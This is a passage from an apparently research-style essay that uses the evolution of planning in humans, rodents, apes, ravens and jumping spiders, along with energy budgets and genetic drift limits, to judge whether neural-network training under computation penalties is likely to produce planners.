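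A training penalty that is the same for every step of thought does not vary in this way. Suppose a plan is worth 5 whenever the planner makes one, and the penalty for thinking is 0 half the time and 12 the other half. A planner that thinks only when the penalty is 0 gains 2.5 per occasion on average. If the penalty is always 6, the same average, planning is never worthwhile. A uniform penalty could therefore suppress planning that survived in our ancestors under equally high average cost pressure.

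### Whether planning needs the extra tissue

The comparison of yearly energy use counts only the extra energy that people use while they plan. If our ancestors could not have planned, or could not have planned well, without a larger brain, then some of the energy that maintains the brain should also be counted as energy for planning, and the comparison understates the total.

Jamadar and colleagues report that signaling in the regions that expanded most in human evolution takes up to 67% more energy than in the older regions that handle sensation and movement. The networks that people use for attention, working memory and decision-making also use more energy at rest than the sensory and motor networks. Bird and primate species whose association areas (regions that combine information from several senses) make up a larger share of the brain show more new behaviors. This correlation doesn't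 show that the extra tissue is for planning, because inventing a behavior can also depend on memory or on copying others.

Nobody has worked out how much of the brain's enlargement is due to planning. If planning accounted for a tenth of it, maintaining that tissue would take 20 to 30 kilocalories a day, roughly 30 to 40 times the energy that an hour of planning adds. The same tissue also serves language, memory and social life, so a person who never planned would still need most of it.

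Planning might account for a large share of the brain's energy use even if people rarely do it. Hagen and colleagues compare the brain to an early mainframe computer, which engineers had to build for the hardest problem it would face, although it met such problems only occasionally. They argue that the brain similarly has spare capacity much of the time, and that people evolved to use it to advise others in return for food, mates or the survival of relatives. Their examples are leaders who settle disputes, shamans who treat illness, and mothers who make decisions for their children. On this view, rare but difficult decisions determine how much brain tissue people need, and advising others helps supply the energy to maintain it.

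If this is right, energy pressure did act on planning, through the size of the brain, and the human case is stronger evidence than it would seem from the extra energy an hour of thought uses. But it is still evidence about a penalty on size, because once the tissue exists, using it for longer takes hardly any more energy.

### How our ancestors afforded large brains

Our ancestors could have fueled a larger brain by taking in more energy, using less of it in other organs, or growing more slowly. They probably did some of each.

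Yegian and colleagues compared energy use in humans and other mammals after adjusting for body size, body fat and outside temperature. Chimpanzees use about as much energy in total as a typical mammal of their size, but 48% more than expected at rest and only about half as much as expected on physical activity. The Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, use 42% more in total. They exceed chimpanzees by 11% at rest and are far more active. The researchers think sweating and bare skin helped make this possible by letting people be active in hot places without overheating. The chimpanzees lived in zoos and sanctuaries, and the researchers estimated the Hadza's resting energy use from body measurements, so both of these inputs are weak. *The aorta in humans and African great apes, and cardiac output* (2023) provides some independent support. It reports that the base of the aorta, the main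 artery leaving the heart, is wider in humans than in chimpanzees and gorillas after adjusting for body mass.

The higher resting rate does not seem to be enough by itself to supply the larger brain. Under the formula that Yegian and colleagues use, an 11% increase for a 47-kilogram person is roughly 115 kilocalories a day, and the larger brain needs 200 to 300. On these rough figures, the rest of the body has to use less energy.

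The best-known explanation for that saving is the expensive tissue hypothesis of Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler, which holds that a smaller gut freed energy for the brain. A smaller gut needs food that is easier to digest, so the hypothesis also requires a better diet. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) points out that the gut shrank about 2.0 to 1.8 million years ago, around the time that *Homo erectus* appeared with a larger brain and smaller teeth. The evidence from other mammals is less favorable. *We Are What, When, And How We Eat* (2024) cites work that found no tendency for species with larger brains to have smaller guts. Ana Navarrete, who worked on a study covered in Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, said that animals with big brains instead had very little body fat. Humans don't fit that pattern, since they have at least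 three times as much body fat as chimpanzees. A general rule across mammals may not hold for humans, who had also raised their total energy use.

A richer diet would have helped support a larger brain in any case. Primate species with large brains for their body size tend to eat more fruit, according to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), although the correlation of about 0.4 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Hagen and colleagues date an increase in meat-eating to about 2.6 million years ago, and human brains have tripled in size since.

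Cooking is a popular explanation for human brain growth because it makes more of the energy in food available and reduces the work of chewing and digestion. Gowlett (2016), in *The discovery of fire by humans*, credits fire with helping to provide the diet that fueled this growth, but also says that direct evidence of early fire is rare and that only from about 1.5 million years ago do a surprising number of sites preserve burnt material. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* (2023) argues that fire came too late to explain how the expansion began, and proposes that fermented food came first. Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, used a mathematical model similar to the one behind the cooking hypothesis and concluded that the expansion didn't depend on cooking.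 *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* (2025) accepts that people cooked fish about 780,000 years ago, but argues that early humans kept fires mainly to preserve and guard meat from large animals, and that stone tools could already have reduced the need to chew. Cooking may therefore have supported later brain growth, but it probably didn't start the expansion.

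Children may meet part of the brain's energy demand by growing slowly. Kuzawa and colleagues found that the brain's demand for glucose peaks at the age when body weight increases most slowly, and that growth speeds up until puberty as the demand falls. These trends don't prove that one causes the other. If slow growth does free energy for the brain, then large brains also delayed maturity and the age at which people could have children, which a count of kilocalories doesn't include. Adults helped children through this longer period of growth. Yegian and colleagues note that foragers obtain enough food to share their surplus with children and grandchildren.

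These accounts explain where the energy came from, but not why natural selection favored using it for brains. *A model for brain life history evolution* (2017) addresses this with a simulation in which brain tissue supports skills and skills bring in food. Selection favors a large brain if extra skill greatly increases the food obtained, the environment is difficult enough to demand high skill, and the brain needs a lot of energy to maintain those skills. Under these conditions, the simulated people reach brain and body sizes on the scale of ancient humans, even though the model includes no social interaction except possibly between mothers and their children. The model treats skill as a single quantity, so the extra food could have come from remembered techniques as much as from planning.

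The human brain therefore became large despite heavy pressure to save energy, because its benefits outweighed the energy it used. Better foraging also supplied more energy to feed the brain. By contrast, good performance does not normally reduce a developer's penalty for computation, and it can never overcome a hard limit on computation.

### The same costs in neural networks

In a neural network, the closest equivalent of maintaining brain tissue is the fixed computation in one forward pass, and the closest equivalent of thinking for longer is writing more reasoning before an answer. Longer thinking adds proportionally far more to a network's computation than to a brain's energy use. An hour of hard thought raises a person's brain energy use by about 5%, while a language model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer runs about 1,100 passes instead of 100, or about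 eleven times the computation. Making a network smaller puts it under a pressure like the one brains evolved under, and the human case is reasonable evidence that planning can survive that pressure. Penalizing long reasoning during training discourages something that took our ancestors almost no extra energy, so the human case is evidence about that penalty only through the time that thinking took.

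## Which environments reward planning, and how unusual humans are

Whether planning was worth our ancestors' time also depended on how much it improved their decisions, which varies greatly between environments. In the 2019 model of Hubinger and colleagues, with a running cost added, planning is worthwhile once the number of distinct instances, N, exceeds a/(1 − λ). If our ancestors lived where N was exceptionally large, humans are weak evidence about networks trained on less varied tasks. We can't measure N for the African past, but researchers can build artificial environments, change one feature at a time and see when planners do better than agents that rely on habit.

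### A simulated chase

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated a prey animal crossing a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, at least 14 moves away. A predator starts at a random place and moves about 1.5 times as fast as the prey on average. It heads for the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves at random.

Some prey plan each move from the current position. They simulate their own possible moves and the predator's replies, score where these lead, and choose a move. The number of simulated states was varied from 1 to 5,000. With 5,000, the prey can look about six moves ahead, less than half the way to safety.

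Other prey rely on habit. They choose one of the routes that earlier brought planning prey to safety, favoring those that have worked best, and follow it to the end whatever the predator does.

The first landscape was an open grid representing open water, where the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Planning prey survived more often when they could see farther, and extra planning then helped them more. But at every visual range, prey with habits survived about as often as the best planners. The successful routes were nearly all alike, running along the edge of the grid and away from the predator, and much the same route worked for all of the predator's more than 200 possible starting squares. N in the 2019 model therefore has to count only situations that need different responses.

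The other landscapes represented land. The prey could see the whole grid except where obstacles blocked the view, and the researchers tested ten levels of clutter with 20 random layouts at each. Prey that planned survived significantly more often than prey that relied on habits only in the middle of the range, where obstacles filled roughly 8% to 15% of the squares. With less clutter, the prey again ran along the edges, and with more, they had few routes to choose from. In the middle range, clumps of obstacles alternated with open ground, so the prey could hide or lure the predator to one side. The right tactic depended on where the predator was at that moment, which a fixed route could not take into account. The advantage of planning also depended on seeing far, since in the most varied layouts, planners that could see only a few squares did no better than habit-based prey with a full view.

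Two features of the simulation make planning look better than it would under cost pressure. First, the predator waits while the prey plans, so the prey loses nothing by planning. Second, the alternative to planning is a fixed route, which is a weak kind of heuristic. A rule such as "keep an obstacle between you and the predator" also involves no comparison of consequences, but it responds to what the predator does. Gradient descent could store such rules in a network, and the simulation didn't test how well they would do.

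Mugan and MacIver also tested a prey that followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned only when it entered well-connected ones. It survived about as often as a prey that planned before every move. This agrees with the view that cost pressure limits planning without eliminating it, since planning only at those points barely affects survival.

Mugan and MacIver compared their layouts with real habitats by measuring how gaps are spread through them. The layouts that rewarded planning resembled savanna, including samples from Botswana's Okavango Delta, which some researchers think is similar to where early human ancestors lived. They suggest that planning became useful when vertebrates moved onto land, where they could see about 100 times farther than in water. *A short natural history of mental time travels*, a review, adds that a neck that can turn the head brings more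 than a million times more space into view. Seeing farther also gives an animal more time to plan. A fish may have about a second to react to what it sees, and a land animal at least 100 times longer.

The savanna landscape can help explain why land animals plan at all, and perhaps why our ancestors planned their movements. It can't explain why people plan years ahead or about things unrelated to space, since many other animals live on savannas and don't plan this way. Mugan and MacIver suggest that brain circuits for spatial planning may have evolved first and later taken on other uses, but their simulation doesn't test this.

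### A laboratory task that did not reward planning

Psychologists often study planning with the "two-step task". In the version used in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016), a volunteer chooses between two spaceships. One usually flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one, but 30% of flights end at the wrong planet. On arrival, the volunteer chooses between two aliens, each of which pays out with a probability that drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

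Flights that land on the less likely planet distinguish planning from habit. Suppose the ship that usually goes to the red planet lands on the purple one, and an alien there gives a reward. Habit favors taking the same ship again, because that choice was rewarded. A planner takes the other ship, because it is more likely to reach the purple planet.

Kool and colleagues simulated players with every mixture of the two strategies, from pure habit to pure planning, and found that they all earned about the same. Two later versions of the task gave nearly the same result. The researchers traced this to five features, and designed a new task that changed all of them:

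| Standard task | Redesigned task |
|---|---|
| Payoffs vary over a narrow range, so options differ little | Payoffs vary over a wide range |
| Payoffs change slowly, so habit can keep up | Payoffs change faster |
| 30% of flights go to the wrong planet | Every ship always reaches the same planet |
| Each planet offers two aliens, so either planet probably has a good one | Each planet has one alien |
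| The player wins or gets nothing, which gives little information | The player receives points equal to the alien's current value |

The first choice matters little in the standard task. On average, the best alien on one planet is about 13 percentage points more likely to pay out than the best alien on the other. Choosing the right ship raises the chance of reaching the better planet from 30% to 70%, so it raises the chance of a payout by only about 5 percentage points (0.4 × 13), even for a player who knows every payoff. Planning adds less than that, because players acting on habit often pick the right ship too.

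No single change helped much, but with all five, the simulated link between planning and earnings was about 230 times stronger than in the standard task, and much stronger than in any version with four. Making payoffs change faster helped only up to a point, beyond which planners had nothing stable to learn. Planning therefore helps most where conditions change enough to make stored answers unreliable, but not so much that the planner's predictions fail. The simulated chase has the same property, since the planning prey had an accurate model of the predator.

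Kool and colleagues then tested 406 people, each on one of the two tasks, and estimated how much each person planned. In the standard task, pure planning earned an estimated 0.4% more points than pure habit. In the redesigned task, it raised estimated earnings from 0.58 to 1.25 points per trial. The paper calls this a 215% increase, but 1.25 is 215% of 0.58, so the increase is about 115%. These estimates compare different people, and those who planned more may also have paid more attention.

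People planned more in the redesigned task. On a scale from 0 for pure habit to 1 for pure planning, the median player scored 0.27 in the standard task and 0.48 in the redesigned one. Kool and colleagues caution that something simpler than a judgment about rewards, such as the possibility of losing points, could have prompted the extra planning.

The 0.27 is also informative because planning earned players almost nothing in the standard task. Kool and colleagues suggest that people may bring expectations to the task from everyday life, where planning is presumably useful more often. Similarly, a network that learned to plan in one phase of training might keep planning in a later phase that doesn't reward it, at least until a penalty on computation removed the ability.

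### How training data compare

These results suggest asking two questions about a network's training. The first is whether the situations it meets need different answers, since a few heuristics are enough if they don't. The second is whether its choices affect what happens next, since otherwise it has no consequences of its own to compare.

| Kind of training | Situations need different answers | Choices affect what comes next |
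|---|---|---|
| Sorting images into fixed categories | Yes, but good heuristics cover most of them | No |
| Playing one board game | Yes, in most positions | Yes |
| Predicting the next word in all kinds of text | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning on long, varied tasks | Yes | Yes |

Hubinger and colleagues suggested keeping AI systems to narrow tasks to make planners less likely. Sorting images fits this advice, since one answer doesn't affect the next. But a task with a narrow subject can still present an enormous number of situations that need different answers. Chess and Sokoban both do, and networks trained on each look ahead. A developer who wants to avoid planners has to restrict the variety of situations and how long their consequences last, not just the subject.

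Next-word prediction offers more variety than any of the artificial environments, but unlike the choice of ship in the two-step task, the network's guess doesn't affect what comes next, because training continues with the word the writer used. Most words also depend on grammar and recent context, which heuristics can handle.

The exception is text whose writers were planning, such as the record of a chess game or a mathematical proof. Predicting such text well may require planning too, as in Kosoy's example of the opponent who plans. These passages are a minority of all text, so they create some pressure to plan, but less than a game does. The goals belong to the people who wrote the text, so this kind of training is weak evidence that the network will acquire a goal of its own.

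Reinforcement learning on long tasks most closely matches the settings where planning helped. A model that repairs a program has to decide which file to read, what to change and what to test, and each step changes what it can usefully do next. Like the prey among the obstacles, it has to respond to what has just happened. Software also tends to behave the same way each time it runs, like the reliable flights in the redesigned task. But feedback that comes only at the end, as a pass or fail, works against planning, because it gives the model as little information as a player gets from either winning or getting nothing.

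As in the example of the forks in a path, a model can store much of what it needs if it trains many times on the same few thousand tasks, but not if the tasks keep changing. Our ancestors also kept facing new situations, so the human case is more informative about reinforcement learning on changing tasks than about the other kinds of training in the table.

### What one species can prove

However well we understood our ancestors' environment, we would still face a selection effect. Most organisms do not plan, but only a species that plans could ask why planning evolved. We would therefore observe planning in our own species even if it almost never evolved.

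Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine this problem for intelligence in general. Some philosophers and technologists had argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom note that intelligence might evolve on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and that in both cases every civilization would find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet. They call this an observation selection effect.

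How much observer selection weakens the evidence depends on an unsettled question about probability. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God created. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favors possibilities with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely before you learn your room number, so once you learn it, heads and tails are equally likely.

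The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because more observers like us would then exist. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, it multiplies the odds of this view by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. They note that some people object to reaching such strong conclusions from so little evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the biological evidence does affect the conclusion.

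Suppose, to use invented numbers, that planning evolves either in half of all lineages with brains or in one in a million. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, if the reference class contains only beings able to ask which is true, you are certain to find that your own species plans in either case, so finding it favors neither. A trait that isn't needed to ask the question can be evidence. If echolocation evolves either on every planet like ours or on 1% of them, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the first possibility by 100. Planning in crows is evidence of this kind, because people could have asked the question on a planet where crows didn't plan.

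One case is enough to show that planners can evolve under cost pressure, so the selection effect doesn't weaken that claim. But it prevents any estimate of how often they evolve. Developers need that estimate because a planner that appears in one training run in ten calls for very different precautions from one that appears in one in a billion.

The timing of evolution puts some limit on how lucky our ancestors were. If many burglars each have an hour to open several locks by trial and error, the few who succeed will have spent about equally long on each difficult lock, even if some were much harder than others, and will have about that much time left. Similarly, if human evolution needed several very improbable steps, these should be spread fairly evenly over the period when Earth can support life.

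Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. If n hard steps have to happen in order, and each has a constant chance of happening over time, the chance of finishing them as early as we did is about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. For seven steps, that is roughly 22%, close to the 21% Robin Hanson calculated with a similar model. For 50 steps, it is about 0.002%. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one such step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If so, the difference between an ape's planning and ours probably didn't require a long run of luck.

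### Planning in other animals

Other species can provide evidence that humans can't, but it is hard to show that an animal compares the consequences of its options rather than following a learned or inherited rule. To test this in rodents, researchers change the value of a reward, its probability or the action that leads to it, and observe how the animal adapts (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023, *Navigation through the complex world*). An animal acting from habit adjusts slowly, while one that plans can adjust at once.

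Rats offer some of the most direct evidence. Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded brain cells that represent a rat's position in a maze. When the rat paused at a fork, the position these cells represented moved ahead of the animal, as if it were considering where the path led. This doesn't prove that the rat compared outcomes. A rat might also use a predictive map, a stored record of which places tend to follow which, to find new routes without simulating each one. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* examines this possibility in a maze whose barriers call for detours and shortcuts.

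Memorized routes are easier to rule out in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (Pereira, Godinho and colleagues, 2026), where the start and the goal changed at random on every trial, so no single route would always work. *Environmental complexity modulates information processing and the balance between decision-making systems* (Mugan, Hoffman and Redish, 2024) reports that the complexity of the environment changes how rodents divide decisions between systems, as the simulated chase would suggest.

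The best-known planning experiments on apes and ravens test whether they will save a useful object for later. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call trained bonobos and orangutans to get food from an apparatus with a tube or a hook. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose from the useful tool and three useless objects, and sent it to another room. An hour later, or 14 hours later in one test, the ape could return and use what it had taken. The apes chose the right tool more often than expected by chance. In similar tests on ravens, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath used a stone that worked an apparatus and a bottle cap that the birds could exchange for food. The ravens did well even after 17 hours, and often passed over a small snack to take the useful object.

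In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) reproduced the main results with a simulated animal that never considers the future. It learns a value for each action and each object. After every event, an object's value moves a fifth of the way toward the value of whatever came next. The apparatus gains value because food follows it, and the tool then gains value because the apparatus follows it.

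In Lind's simulation, the good food is worth 6 and the snack is worth 2. If we ignore the small penalty for each action, the stone is worth about 3 after eight rewarded trials, the minimum that the ravens had with it. The bottle cap is worth almost 6 after 35 trials, the number they had with it. The simulated raven therefore usually prefers either object to the snack, without imagining a later meal.

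Lind concludes only that learning of this kind could explain the results. The simulation underestimated how well the real ravens did with the stone, and Lind thinks this may be because they had long experience with people and objects. The same doubt applies to other tests of apes. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans can keep an object and exchange it for food after a long delay, but acknowledges that the strategy they used is unknown.

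Training can't explain the results from *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunts other spiders. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a spider stood on a tower and could see two raised paths, one leading to lures made from prey and the other to dead leaves. To reach the lures without getting wet, the spider had to climb down, walk away from the lures and find the start of the right path. The researchers removed the lures once the spider had left the tower. Each spider had one trial and no practice, and 251 chose the correct path while 15 chose the wrong one.

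A simpler rule might be enough for this. Hill's *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus* found that spiders of a related genus make detours by remembering where the prey is and heading for a visible object, such as part of a plant, that may lead to it. *Portia* might similarly look for the path that connects to the prey, remember where it starts and go there. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that 15 species of jumping spider passed a similar test, and that they seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. Choosing a path this way involves tracing where it leads, but not necessarily comparing it with others.

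If *Portia* does plan, that bears on an objection to the comparison with evolution. Critics argue that humans plan partly because the genome is far too small to store the wiring of a large brain. Humans have about 85 billion neurons, while even spiders much larger than *Portia* have only tens of thousands. Listing the connections of a spider with 50,000 neurons and 1,000 connections each (the second figure is invented) would take about 800 million bits. A genome the size of ours could hold that list, so a spider with a genome of similar size would face a far milder bottleneck than we do. Planning in such a spider would suggest that a varied environment can favor planners even when the genome has room for many more heuristics.

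The other dispute is about which constraints planning can survive. Cross and colleagues report that *Portia* inspects a scene slowly and methodically, and that it normally took a minute or longer to respond in tests where the number of prey changed. *Portia* has a small brain but can take its time, which is the opposite of the situation of a network that can be large but has to answer quickly. *Portia* is therefore possible evidence that planning can survive a strict limit on size, but little evidence about whether it can survive a penalty on running time.

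Another comparison supports the importance of variety. In the Philippines, one species of *Portia* lives both in a lowland rainforest with many kinds of prey spiders and in a highland pine forest with fewer. Cross and colleagues report that the rainforest spiders relied more on trial and error when luring prey and when escaping from an unfamiliar trap surrounded by water. Trial and error isn't planning, but because both populations belong to one species, the difference is harder to attribute to brain size.

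Even if rats, apes, ravens and spiders all plan, we can't count them as four independent cases. Rats and apes are both mammals, and the ancestors of mammals and ravens separated about 300 million years ago, when they already had brains. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees* argues that working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, goes back to an ancestor that all of these animals share. If working memory took extraordinary luck to evolve, planning could still look easy to evolve in every descendant of that ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of eyes, which evolved in many lineages but all rely on proteins that their common ancestor already had. This objection matters less for current AI systems, because engineers supply a form of working memory. A transformer can draw on everything in its current input.

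Shulman and Bostrom also warn that an animal's abilities may rest on methods that don't extend to human-level thought, as chess programs are excellent at chess and useless for most other things. A spider that finds its way to prey may be using a method that couldn't be extended to planning a career. But the absence of another species that plans as far ahead as we do isn't good evidence that such planning is rare, because humans have taken over the niche such a species would occupy and other hominids have died out.

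The animals in these experiments are not a random sample either, because researchers tend to test species that already seem clever. The four promising cases still make it unlikely that planning depends on a one-in-a-billion accident, but they don't show what share of lineages would evolve it under a given cost pressure.

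## How finely natural selection could act on the cost of thinking

Natural selection can act on a difference in energy use only if that difference changes how many offspring an animal leaves by enough to outweigh chance. For our ancestors, the energy needed to maintain a large brain easily met this condition, but the energy used in a few minutes of thought did not. Selection could therefore act on the brain as a whole but had much less influence over each computation. Gradient descent does not have this limit, so it might remove planning that survived in people only because selection was too weak to remove it.

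### When luck outweighs selection

Some people leave more children than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, such as an accident or a good harvest. Gene variants therefore become more or less common partly by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. Drift is stronger in small populations, just as the share of heads tends to stray further from half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand. Its strength depends on the effective population size, Ne, the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would lose genetic diversity to drift as fast as the real one. Ne is usually much smaller than the number of individuals alive.

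Drift takes on the order of 2Ne generations to make a common variant universal or eliminate it. In that time, a variant that lowers fitness (the number of offspring an individual can expect, relative to others) by s per generation falls behind by roughly 2Ne × s. If this product is well below 1, chance mostly decides the outcome. Selection therefore can't reliably act on a difference in fitness smaller than about

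1/(2Ne)

This is the limit for species like ours, in which each individual carries two copies of most genes. *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a textbook chapter, puts the historical Ne of humans at about 10,000, which makes the limit 0.00005, or 0.005%. Free-living bacteria often have an Ne of about 100 million, so their limit is thousands of times lower.

To apply this to thinking, we need to know how much fitness drops for a given amount of wasted energy. We assume for now that wasting 1% of resting energy lowers fitness by 0.1%. That is 20 times the limit, so selection would remove the waste. At the same ratio, wasting 0.01% would lower fitness by 0.001%, a fifth of the limit, and selection would mostly fail to remove that waste.

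A standard formula in population genetics gives the chance that a new variant will eventually spread to everyone. With 10,000 breeding individuals, that chance is 1 in 20,000 for a variant that has no effect on fitness. It is almost the same, 1 in 25,000, for a variant that lowers fitness by 0.001%, but only about 1 in 10²⁰ for one that lowers it by 0.1%. A variant exactly at the limit is about a third as likely to spread to everyone as a neutral one, so selection weakens gradually around the limit.

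### From wasted energy to lost offspring

The conversion from energy to fitness in that example is an assumption, and it may be too mild. Ilker and Hinczewski (2018), in *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation between metabolic costs*, derived one from a model in which an organism divides its energy between maintaining its body and growing. If a mutation uses extra energy and the organism can't take in more, it grows more slowly and reproduces later. The loss of fitness is about

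ln(R) × (share of resting energy wasted)

where R is the average number of offspring per individual. Suppose R is 4 and the waste makes each generation 1% longer. In the time that others take to multiply by 4, the wasteful lineage multiplies by only 4^(1/1.01), or about 3.95, so its fitness is about 1.4% lower. This is 14 times the loss in the assumed conversion. Wasting 0.01% of resting energy would then be nearly three times the limit instead of a fifth of it.

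For growth patterns like those of real species, including multicellular ones, the simple formula stayed within 50% of the full model's result. The model assumes that organisms can't take in more energy, but people can often eat a little more, so a well-fed person might lose almost no fitness from using extra energy. But large brains may well have slowed children's growth, as extra energy use does in the model. For our ancestors, the true conversion from energy use to fitness loss probably varied with how hungry they were.

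Experiments on this conversion mostly use microbes. In one, researchers made bacteria produce the proteins for digesting lactose when no lactose was present. The bacteria's growth slowed by more than a simple proportional rule predicts. Schavemaker and Lynch (2025), in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, suggest that the unneeded proteins may also have interfered with the rest of the cell, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of energy.

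Biologists have used the same kind of conversion to ask whether selection can remove a useless gene. Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, estimated the energy that cells spend on a gene, and the 2022 chapter builds on their method. A bacterium has a small energy budget and a large Ne, so selection can remove useless insertions as short as 10 letters of DNA. In a typical animal cell, even 100,000 extra letters use only about a millionth of the energy budget. This is far below the human limit, so selection can't remove them to save energy, which helps explain why genomes like ours hold so much DNA with no known use. Making proteins takes much more energy, so even in animals, selection can sometimes remove an unneeded gene that produces a lot of protein.

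The figures for proteins are in dispute. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* argues that Lynch and Marinov's value for the energy needed to make an amino acid is at least 84 times too high for the bacterium *E. coli*, and *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* repeats the criticism in a reply to Lynch. Part of the gap arises because Lynch's figures include the energy that a cell could have released by burning the raw materials, while the critics count only the energy it spends on building. The dispute hardly affects estimates for the brain, which rest on measurements of the whole organ's energy use.

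### Which kinds of waste were large enough

The brain's 350 kilocalories a day are a fifth of the body's resting energy use, so the resting total is about 1,750. The table compares several uses of energy with the limit of 0.00005 under both conversions. The second conversion uses Ilker and Hinczewski's formula with four offspring per individual. The formula leaves out any benefit from the tissue or the thought.

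| Use of energy | Share of resting energy | Multiple of the limit, assumed conversion | Multiple of the limit, growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the tissue added since our ancestors had chimpanzee-sized brains | 11–17% | 230–340 | About 3,000 |
| One minute a day spent thinking instead of gathering food | 0.5% | 10 | 130 |
| One hour a day of hard thought during rest | 0.04% | 0.8 | 12 |
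| One minute a day of hard thought during rest | 0.0007% | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The added tissue is far above the limit under either conversion. A minute of pointless thought during rest is below it under either, so selection could not have removed a mental habit that wasted so little. An hour a day is above the limit under one conversion and below it under the other, so it is uncertain whether selection could have acted on it.

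The second row counts lost food as wasted energy, using the earlier example of a forager who gathers 500 kilocalories an hour. This exaggerates the loss for someone who already has enough to eat. Even so, under the milder conversion, about six seconds a day of needless hesitation while gathering food would reach the limit. Selection could therefore act much more easily on time pressure than on the energy used in thinking, at least when there was something better to do with the time.

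But selection can remove a wasteful computation only if the loss is large enough and a mutation can remove that computation without much other harm. Genes build and regulate whole classes of neurons, so it's hard to see how a mutation could stop people from reconsidering a route they already know without affecting how they think about anything else. Mutations can more easily change the size of a brain region, how quickly people tire or how impulsive they are. Selection could adjust these general traits, but it had no direct way to adjust each computation.

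### Many small effects can add up

The drift limit applies to each gene variant separately, so selection may still be able to change a trait when every variant affecting it falls below the limit. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes. Each gene had two versions, one of which gave 1% higher fitness than the other. Individuals carried one copy of each gene, so the limit was 1/40, or 2.5%, and every gene's effect was below it.

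Selection had little effect on any single gene. The better version was present roughly two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time under pure chance. But across 1,000 genes, selection raised the average number of better versions from 500 to well over 600, which chance would almost never produce. Similarly, if hundreds of genes each slightly affect how readily people stop to think, selection could have made people think more sparingly even though no single change exceeded the limit.

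The same arithmetic bears on whether our ancestors' brains could have grown without being useful. Genomes grew because insertions too small for selection to remove kept accumulating, and brains might have grown through similarly small steps. One extra gram of brain uses about 0.014% of resting energy, which is below the limit under the assumed conversion. A mutation that removes a gram would then be about 1.8 times as likely to spread as one that adds a gram. Useless growth would continue only if mutations that enlarge the brain were at least 1.8 times as common as those that shrink it, which isn't absurd. Under the growth model, they would have to be nearly 3,000 times as common. The drift explanation therefore requires that extra energy use reduce fitness only mildly and that mutations enlarge brains more often than they shrink them. It also doesn't explain why human brains grew so much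 more than those of other apes, which also have a small Ne.

### Bits per generation and weights per step

Another measure of how finely selection works is how much information it can add to a genome. Kimura's (1961) *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* defined an organism's genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance.

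In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a simple version of the resulting limit. If two parents have 16 children and two survive to reproduce, selection supplies at most 3 bits, because keeping one child in eight takes three halvings. Yudkowsky put the realistic maximum for mammals at about 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes in the population. Robert Worden argued in 1995 that the typical rate is a small fraction of a bit. David MacKay replied in 1999 that the maximum is about 1 bit if all variation comes from mutation, but that sexual reproduction, which reshuffles existing variants, can raise the rate to the order of √G, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 10⁹ bits, √G is about 32,000.

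Yudkowsky also used the 1-bit limit to calculate that the useful part of the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes, but added a warning after a simulation failed to reproduce the result. Hledík and colleagues later proved a general upper limit, which explains why the older estimates were too strict. Let C be the number of bits by which selection changes the odds of becoming a parent. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half reproduces equally, C is 1, and the older reasoning would allow 1 bit per generation. The proven limit for a sexual population of N individuals is 2N × C bits per generation, because each of the N offspring has two parents and selection can influence each choice of parent. When C is 1, the limit for 10,000 individuals is 20,000 bits.

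A population gets near the upper limit only when selection on each gene is weak. Hledík and colleagues illustrate the limit with N = 10,000 and C = 0.03, which allows 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits in a million generations. This is about a tenth of the maximum the human genome could hold. They think our ancestors are unlikely to have gained that much, because some selection was strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

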